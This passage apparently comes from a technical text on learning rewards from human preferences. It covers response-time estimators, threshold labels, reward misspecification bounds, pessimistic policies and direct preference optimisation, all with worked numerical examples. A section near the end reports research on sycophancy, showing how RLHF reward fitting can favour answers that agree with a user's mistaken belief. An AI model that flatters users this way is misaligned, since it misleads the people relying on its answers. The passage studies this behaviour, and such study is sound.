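If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is 2p − 1, and the reward gap equals h times the average choice divided by the average time. For example, when h is 0.5 and the gap is 1, the average choice is 0.462 and the average time is 0.231, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.462/0.231 = 1.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, base an estimator on this ratio, assuming that everyone has the same reward function. People usually judge each pair only once, so the analyst needs a model to predict its average time, and errors in that prediction could distort the reward. The method therefore starts with rough estimates of the gap, ṽ, and of the average time, t̃. With h = 1, it then chooses the gap v that minimises the average of

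(z − (t − t̃)ṽ − vt̃)²,

where z is the choice and t the recorded time. An error in t̃ now matters only in combination with an error in ṽ. If both are 10% too high, the final estimate is only about 1% too high.

For rewards built from features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated weights grows exponentially with the weights' size when the analyst uses only choices, but linearly when the analyst also uses response times. The last column of the table follows from their formula. Their method also beat the choice-only method in a test on pairs of images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model.

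*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) estimates the average choice divided by the average response time, without predicting the average time itself. If z is the choice and t is the response time, this ratio is the value of g that minimises the average of tg²/2 − zg. The method works for any model that expresses the ratio as a function of the reward. The paper tests it on people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. After being fitted to 100 choices per person, the method predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%, lower than that of a model fitted to choices alone. It also implied that people were more patient than the choices-only model did.

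The same ratio can help a model adapt to someone new. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) gave a language model 16 choices between pairs of foods, made by people outside its training data. The model predicted these people's other choices with 63% accuracy from choices alone and 71% when response times were added. The paper calls adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", but its theorem concerns one simple kind of network. Enough varied choices by one person identify that person's weights under Bradley–Terry, up to scale.

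### Recovering the average from anonymous answers

The two populations from earlier whose choices look the same differ in their response times. In the first, everyone prefers A by 0.15. In the second, 65% prefer A by 1.5 and 35% prefer B by 4. With h = 0.5, the average response time is 0.250 in the first population and 0.180 in the second. In the second population, people who choose B also answer faster than those who choose A, taking 0.144 on average compared with 0.211. In the first population, the average is the same for both choices.

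The ratio for a shared reward still gives the wrong answer in the divided population. It puts A ahead by 0.21, although A is worse by 0.425 on average. The ratio in effect weights people by how long they take to choose, so those with the strongest preferences, who choose fastest, count least.

Echenique and colleagues solve this problem by giving each answer a score based on its response time. The score is positive for A and negative for B, and its average for a person with drift v is exactly v. With h = 0.5, a choice of A scores 3.0 after 0.1 units of time, 0.65 after 0.2 and almost zero after 0.5. The average score then converges to the population's average reward gap, even if each person answers once and anonymously. If rewards are linear in known features, regressing the scores on the feature differences gives the population's average weights.

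This requires the boundary h, which the method estimates from very fast answers. Drift has little effect over a very short time, so the rarity of such answers depends mainly on the boundary. Let L(λ) be the average of exp(−λt), which for large λ depends mostly on the fastest answers. As λ grows, −log L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches h, but slowly. Echenique and colleagues therefore use

(log L(λ) − log L(4λ))/√(2λ),

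which cancels the largest part of the error. With h = 0.5, no preference between the options and λ = 25, the first formula gives 0.40 and the second 0.50.

In simulations with varied tastes, the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate stopped falling as the data grew, even when the analyst knew the boundary. The error of the new estimate kept falling and was only moderately larger when the analyst had to estimate the boundary.

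The researchers also used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between payments now and later. They sampled up to 5,000 of these choices, ignored who had made them, and tried to recover the average weights on money and delay. The direction of the estimated weights was about 4 degrees from the target, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for Bradley–Terry, a modest gain on a problem with two weights. Because the target was an average of Bradley–Terry estimates for each person, the test could not show whether response times recover a common scale.

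### Separating caution from the rate of evidence

The model assumes that one unit of reward always produces one unit of drift. If it instead produces k units, then β = 2hk. We can estimate h and the drift from response times, but the drift is k times the reward gap, and we cannot separate k from the gap. We can therefore tell a careful person from a hasty one, but not a strong preference from evidence that accumulates quickly.

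For example, the minority in the divided population might have a reward gap of −1 and β = 4, instead of −4 and β = 1. If their β is higher because their boundary is four times as high, they take 1.93 units of time on average instead of 0.12, and the analyst can detect the difference. If k is four times as high instead, their choices and times are unchanged. Averaging rewards across people therefore requires assuming that k is the same for everyone. Similarly, when a question is hard to judge, a slow answer may reflect a small reward gap or a low k.

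The estimator for anonymous answers also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries differ, their estimate converges to the lowest one, because people with low boundaries give most of the fastest answers. Suppose nearly everyone has h = 0.5 but a few have h = 0.25. With enough data, the method gives a score of about 0.07 to a choice of A made after 0.1 units, when the correct score for most people is 3.0. One remedy is to estimate a boundary for each known group, such as users of the same interface, but boundaries can also vary within groups.

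### Inferring preferences without a noise distribution

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses response times to compare the rewards of two options, A and B, without assuming a particular noise distribution. In its model, the felt gap between A and B is the true reward gap plus noise that averages zero, and people answer faster when the felt gap is further from zero. If people have chosen A at least as often as B by every possible deadline, then A's reward must be at least as high as B's.

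To see why, note that larger felt gaps produce faster answers. The condition therefore means that d is at least δ at least as often as it is at most −δ, for every positive δ. The average of d is

∫ [P(d ≥ δ) − P(d ≤ −δ)] dδ,

taken over all positive δ, so it cannot be negative. Because the noise averages zero, this average is the true reward gap.

The condition prevents a wrong conclusion in the example where unusual noise made a person choose B 90% of the time although A's reward was 1 higher. B wins by less than 1 in that example, while A's rarer wins are by more than 14. The fastest answers are therefore all for A, so the condition fails for B and the analyst draws no conclusion. The condition also fails in the divided population, where the very fastest answers favour B by about two to one.

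This method recovers the order of two rewards but not the size of the gap. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank gaps. Suppose a person chooses A over B 80% of the time. The felt gap is then below zero 20% of the time, so by symmetry it is more than twice the true gap 20% of the time. Larger felt gaps produce faster choices, so these are the fastest quarter of the choices of A, and the 25th percentile of the times for those choices corresponds to twice the true gap. If the time found the same way for A over C is shorter, A is further above C than above B, so B is better than C even if nobody compared B with C. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues must assume that the same felt gap always takes the same time, apart from independent noise, which may not hold if some pairs take longer to read.

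### Reading time and long answers

Recorded times usually include time spent reading, which makes the estimated gap too small if it isn't removed. With h = 0.5, an extra 0.05 units of time in every record would shrink an estimated gap of 1 to 0.82 and a gap of 6 to 3.7. Sawarni and colleagues argue that a small mistake about reading time has only a second-order effect on their estimates. That is true of errors in the predicted average time, but reading time left in every record also changes the ratio directly.

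Reading time distorts the boundary estimate even more, because it removes the very fast answers. With a reading time of 0.1 and λ = 25, the corrected formula gives about 1.56 instead of 0.5, and the error grows with λ. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate a constant reading time together with the boundary from three values of λ. They leave open how to handle reading time that varies between people or questions.

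Response time varies a lot with the length of the text. One proposal is to handle long answers by adding a feature to the drift. But this would push the evidence towards one of the answers, whereas reading two long answers delays the decision whichever one the person prefers.

### Response times from language-model annotators

*ResponseRank* tested its method on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared language models' answers. The method ranks each annotator's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster ones. It assumes only that stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices within each group of comparisons. With simulated times, the method matched Bradley–Terry using 61–83% as much data.

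The real response times did not help. The paper suggests this may be because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge several categories and write justifications, which added to the recorded time. Simpler annotation tasks might give better results.

Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair was more useful. Using it to rank comparisons raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test by 3 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using annotators' own reports of whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement gives direct evidence of the choice probability for a pair, but it cannot distinguish weak preferences from conflicting ones.

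### Asking whether an answer passes a threshold

An analyst can ask people whether each answer meets a fixed standard, instead of timing their choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* calls these judgements anchor labels. Unlike the anchor actions used for sequential choices, they don't require the analyst to know any rewards in advance.

In the paper's Gaussian reward model, where each answer's reward has a mean m and a standard deviation s, the probability that a beats b is

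Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean.

Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, fix both the scale and the level. If an answer passes them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then z₁ = (m − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (m − τ₂)/s, so

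s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and m = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. Answer B passes the first 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time, while answer D passes them 69% and 31% of the time. Both have a mean of 1, but B has a standard deviation of 1 and D has a standard deviation of 2. If A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, D beats it 33% of the time and B beats it 24% of the time. An analyst who fitted Bradley–Terry to these two comparisons would wrongly conclude that D is better than B.

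If the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt, they also determine the unknown constants between prompts, so the analyst can compare a poem's reward with a program's. They don't let the analyst compare rewards between people, because a high pass rate may come from lenient annotators. The formulas also depend on rewards being normally distributed.

In the paper's experiments, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model and from language models acting as judges. The estimated variances may therefore partly reflect how hard the judges' scores were to predict, rather than how much people disagreed. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref comparisons and one judge's labels scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry and 73.2% for a Gaussian model without anchors. Some of that gain may come from the judge's knowledge of which answers are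 good. On PPE-P, another test of reward models, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

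## When does a wrong reward estimate produce a bad policy?

An estimate can be far from the true reward and still lead to the right decision. If options A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, an assistant that supplies the option with the highest estimate will supply A even if the estimates are 50, 3 and −7. Estimates of 1.4, 1.5 and 0 are much closer to the true rewards, but they lead the assistant to supply B.

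### Wrong constants and wrong scales

If a reward estimate is off only by an added constant or a positive scale factor, the best option stays the same, but the scale matters when a developer trades the reward off against something else.

Training a language model usually involves such a trade-off. Liu and colleagues describe the standard objective, which is to choose a policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π, π_ref).

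Here π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and τ is the weight on a penalty for moving away from it. Developers add the penalty because the learned reward is imperfect and the policy might exploit its weaknesses. The calculation that turned an entropy bonus into the softmax rule also gives the solution here:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the probabilities, even if the constant differs between prompts, because it cancels in normalization. The scale of the rewards still matters, because tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing τ by three.

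Suppose the reference policy chooses A, B and C equally often and τ = 1. A policy trained on the true rewards chooses A 67% of the time, while one trained on estimates that are three times the true rewards chooses A 95% of the time. The overestimate lowers the policy's score, measured as true reward minus the penalty, from 1.31 to 1.06, barely above the reference policy's 1.00.

The average true reward still rises, from 1.58 to 1.95, because the estimates rank the options correctly. Inflation is more dangerous when the estimates also contain other errors, because it weakens the penalty that limits the damage from those errors. Inflation can occur because annotators have β = 3 but the analyst sets β to 1. The penalty is also effectively weaker on prompts where annotators choose more carefully.

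### Rewards that rank policies the same way

In a problem with several steps, two rewards can look very different and still put all policies in the same order of expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat such rewards as equivalent. Two rewards are equivalent in this sense exactly when they differ only by a combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and changes that move reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every step is potential shaping with the same potential in every state.

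Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC to measure how far two rewards are from being equivalent. It first removes differences that do not affect the order of policies. For a single choice among A, B and C, this means subtracting each reward's average over the three options and rescaling the result to length 1. The distance is then half the length of the difference between the two results. It is 0 if the two rewards order all policies the same way and 1 if they order them in opposite ways. Swapping the rewards of A and B in the example gives a distance of 0.5.

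This distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. If someone switches to a policy that is at least as good under the estimate, the loss in true return, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. A matching lower bound shows that whenever the distance is large, some such switch is harmful.

### Errors in β are harmless by this standard

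A wrong β only rescales the estimated reward, up to potential shaping, so the order of policies is still correct under both the soft Bellman equation and the Boltzmann-rational model. The change from 67% to 95% is therefore not a harm by this standard, which depends only on the order of policies.

Skalse and Abate also characterise every other error that these models tolerate. The estimate stays close to the truth exactly when the person behaves as the assumed model would predict for someone with a slightly different reward. For example, the person might follow softmax but overrate C by 0.1 because its format is familiar.

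An estimate that only has to identify the best option can be wrong in more ways. Suppose a person picks their favorite option, A, 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random from all three options. A softmax fit estimates A's reward as 3.3 higher than that of both B and C. An assistant that supplies A is right, but if A runs out, the estimates give it no reason to prefer B to C, even if the person does.

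### Small errors in the discount factor or the transitions

In the earlier example, choosing A leaves the person tired the next day, while choosing B or C leaves them rested. The total values of A, B and C are 2, 2.8 and 1.8 when γ = 0.9. Suppose the analyst instead assumes γ = 0.89, fixes the reward of a tired day at 0, and estimates the reward of a rested day as x. Then for any x, rewards of 2 for A, 2.8 − 0.89x for B and 1.8 − 0.89x for C fit the person's choices perfectly.

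If an assistant uses these estimates with the correct discount factor, it values B at 2.8 + 0.01x. When x is −100, that value is 1.8, so the assistant chooses A, although B is worth 0.8 more to the person. A smaller error in γ would need a more extreme x to cause the same loss, but if x is unbounded, any error, however small, can cause it. An assistant that also planned with γ = 0.89 would still choose B here, because the two errors cancel.

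Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged and every environment in which actions affect what happens next. Any error in γ, however small, makes the worst-case STARC distance at least 0.5. This is because some rewards produce identical behaviour under one discount factor but rank policies in nearly opposite orders under another, and no single estimate can be closer than 0.5 to both of two rewards that are 1 apart.

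They prove the same for errors about transitions, because an analyst can infer from behaviour only an action's average reward over its possible next states. Suppose a person crossing a slippery floor steps to the right and is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally forward or diagonally back. Landing straight to the right is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2, so the step is worth 1 on average. An analyst who thinks that steps always land where the person aims will conclude that landing straight to the right is worth 1. A robot with better grip that acts on this estimate will move straight to the right, which is the outcome the person least wants.

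An error of less than one percentage point in the measured choice probabilities can also reverse the estimated ranking. With β = 1, a person with rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 chooses A 33.7% of the time, and a person with the opposite rewards chooses it 33.0% of the time. Skalse and Abate count this reversal as the largest possible error because they measure losses relative to the range of possible returns, but here that range is only 0.02 for a single choice. Excluding rewards close to zero does not solve the problem, because adding 10 to all three rewards makes them large without changing the differences.

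### Conditions that limit the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they begin with a negative result. For any recorded dataset of continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the analyst assumes, yet whose reward the analyst gets badly wrong.

The construction adds a narrow spike of probability at each recorded action, but only for certain rewards. For example, multiplying the probability density by a billion over an interval 10⁻¹⁵ wide adds only about a millionth to the total probability. But it makes an action recorded in that interval a billion times more likely under those rewards, so an analyst who knew about the spike would infer one of those rewards. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The spikes must fall exactly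 on the recorded actions, and a person whose choice probabilities had such spikes would hardly ever take those actions.

Their positive result assumes that the true reward is unique and that the log-likelihood is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount c in every direction. Let D be the average KL divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and those the assumed model predicts at the true reward. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2D/c.

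With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward has an average log-likelihood at most D higher than the true reward's, because no model can do better than the true probabilities. Strong concavity means that a reward at distance e from the best fit has an average log-likelihood at least ce²/2 lower. So if the true reward is at distance e from the best fit, ce²/2 is at most D.

The person who chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise follows softmax chooses A over B 70.8% of the time instead of 73.1%, which gives D = 0.0013. If the analyst knows that reward gaps are at most 2, c is 0.105 and the error is at most 0.16. The actual error is 0.11. If gaps can be as large as 6, c drops to 0.0025 and the bound rises to 1.04. The same noise reversed a ranking in the earlier four-option example, where one gap was 6.

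Hong and colleagues also prove that D grows at most in proportion to an error in γ or in the transition probabilities, but the constants are large. With three actions, rewards of at most 2 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound on D is 10.9, too high to be informative. The result guarantees that the error disappears as the model improves, but it does not show how accurate the model has to be.

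Their experiments suggest that ordinary biases do less damage than these bounds allow. In simulated grids, when people were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping, the reward error grew no faster than the divergence between their behaviour and the model's. Ten people also played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and the analyst had to infer where the landing pad was. The error fell steadily as the model of the players improved. But each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, which leaves little room for very different rewards to explain the same behaviour.

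### Why the two analyses disagree in tone

Both sets of theorems can be true because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues' assumptions rule out the ambiguity that causes the problem in the example with γ = 0.89. If the analyst already knows that a rested day is worth 2, the wrong discount factor only changes the estimated gap between A and B from 1 to 0.98. Skalse and Abate instead ask what could happen under any reward, including one that gives a rested day −100. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

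The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are very close to rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 by this measure, but they lead to opposite decisions. Skalse and Abate criticise parameter distance for this reason. Hong and colleagues defend it because the analyst may not know where someone will use the reward, and even a small disagreement can cause a large loss in some environments. Their positive theorem therefore bounds the error in the reward, not the harm done by a policy trained on it.

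The optimistic analysis applies best when the analyst has a few unknown weights to estimate and good reason to trust the rest of the model. A neural network that can assign almost any reward to any state is closer to the case Skalse and Abate describe.

### When the estimate converges but the policy fails

Sampling error can produce a bad policy even if the softmax model is exactly right. Suppose people compare A with B 1,000 times but B with C only once, and the analyst caps every estimated gap at 5. C wins its single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood puts C 5 above B, and an assistant that picks the option with the highest estimate supplies C. Supplying C instead of A loses 2 units of reward, so the expected loss is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54. More comparisons of A with B do not reduce this loss.

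Yet the estimate converges in one sense. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that when rewards are linear in known features, the squared error in the reward gaps, averaged over the n comparisons in the data, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the example, the error in the gap between B and C is 6, but it contributes only 36/1,001 = 0.036 to this average. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward does not give errors less weight when the comparisons are rare, and it tends to select options whose rewards are overestimated.

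Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which this policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for any n above 1. In the same problem, a pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The pessimistic method takes all the rewards that fit the data nearly as well as the best estimate and scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, relative to a reference option. It then chooses the policy with the highest score. With B as the reference, A's estimated advantage is 1.00 with a standard error of 0.07, so A scores about 0.86. A single win for C is compatible, at the 5% level, with a reward 2.9 below B's, so C scores −2.9 and the method chooses A.

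This works because no policy's score exceeds its true value if the true reward is among those considered. The chosen policy is therefore worth at least its own score, which is at least the best policy's score. So the loss is at most the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy. Uncertainty about other policies does not affect this limit, so the data need to cover only the best policy well.

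If A were the option with a single comparison, the pessimistic method would choose B and lose 1. The method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the comparisons cover well. An analyst can improve coverage by asking people about the pairs whose differences are most uncertain after earlier comparisons.

This calculation is hard to carry out for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty for moving away from a reference policy serves a similar purpose, because it keeps the trained policy near familiar answers. How well the penalty works depends on the reference policy. Suppose C has won its only comparison, so that the estimates for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 5. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, the trained policy chooses C 98% of the time. If the reference policy instead chooses C only 0.1% of the time and chooses A and B equally often, the trained policy chooses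 C 7% of the time. Tripling the estimates would raise that to 99.7%, so estimates on the wrong scale can remove the penalty's protection.

### When the fit reverses which answers score higher

A misspecified model can misrepresent which kind of answer people favour, even with unlimited data on every pair. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies language models' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In its counterexample, answers G and H agree with the user, while K and L correct the mistake. The middle columns show how often people choose the answer on the left over the one at the top.

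| Answer | Share of reference policy | Over H | Over K | Over L | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (agrees) | 10% | 49.1% | 41.4% | 12.6% | −0.27 |
| H (agrees) | 50% | – | 35.6% | 98.0% | 0.02 |
| K (corrects) | 30% | – | – | 5.6% | 0.15 |
| L (corrects) | 10% | – | – | – | −0.28 |

Across pairs with one agreeing and one non-agreeing answer, the log odds that people prefer the agreeing answer average 0.316. If Bradley–Terry were correct, the average reward of agreeing answers would be exactly 0.316 higher than that of non-agreeing answers. But people prefer H to L, L to K and K to H, so no reward fits all the pairs. The limiting estimate gives agreeing answers an average reward 0.066 lower than non-agreeing answers.

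The score equations help explain the reversal. Adding the equations for G and H cancels the comparisons between those two, so the fitted model must predict that agreeing answers beat correcting ones at their actual rate of 48%. The 98% win rate of H over L contributes log odds of 3.9, which is enough to dominate the average log odds but has much less influence on the number of wins.

The case is more worrying if we swap the labels "agrees" and "corrects", because the log odds then favour correction but the fitted reward favours agreement. Training raises the share of agreeing answers from 40% to 42% with τ = 1, and to 67% with τ = 0.1.

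Shapira and colleagues prove that the reversal cannot happen if the average log odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for pairs with one answer of each kind, and all true and fitted probabilities for those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the counterexample this threshold is almost 9, far above the average log odds of 0.316, so the guarantee is of little use when some choices are very lopsided.

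Average rewards predict the direction of change only when the penalty is strong enough. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers correct the user and have an estimated reward of 1. The other half agree with the user and have an estimated reward of 0, except for 1% of them, which the reward model overrates at 4. With τ = 1, training raises the share of correcting answers to 64%. If a scale error triples every estimate, training shifts so much probability to the few overrated answers that 99% of answers agree with the user.

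Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a language model's first answer. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common as the number of answers grew, while on the other prompts it made agreement less common. They used different instructions to generate the two kinds of answer, so differences in style may explain part of the gap in scores.

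### Training a policy directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the trained policy to express the reward as τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, which cancels in comparisons. Substituting this into Bradley–Terry with β = 1 gives

P(a over b) = σ(τ log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − τ log[π(b)/π_ref(b)]),

and training chooses the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely.

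With unlimited data, training a policy directly on comparisons gives the same policy as fitting a reward to them and then maximising it with the penalty, provided the policy can take any form and the comparisons connect all the answers. Direct training therefore produces the same errors. Annotators with β = 3 still produce a policy that chooses A 95% of the time, and the misspecified fit in the counterexample changes the share of agreeing answers by the same amount.

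Poor coverage can do more harm in direct preference optimisation than with a separate reward model. If people compare only A with B, the likelihood depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B). With a uniform reference and τ = 1, a policy that chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% fits as well as one that chooses them with probabilities of 1.5%, 0.5% and 98%. A separate reward model would have no data on C either, but the penalty for departing from the reference would apply to every answer the policy produces. The policy would choose C 98% of the time only if the reward model rated C about 4.2 above A. The likelihood in direct preference optimisation contains no such penalty on C, so the result depends on how the network generalises from A and B. New comparisons that include the answers the policy starts to produce would supply the missing information.
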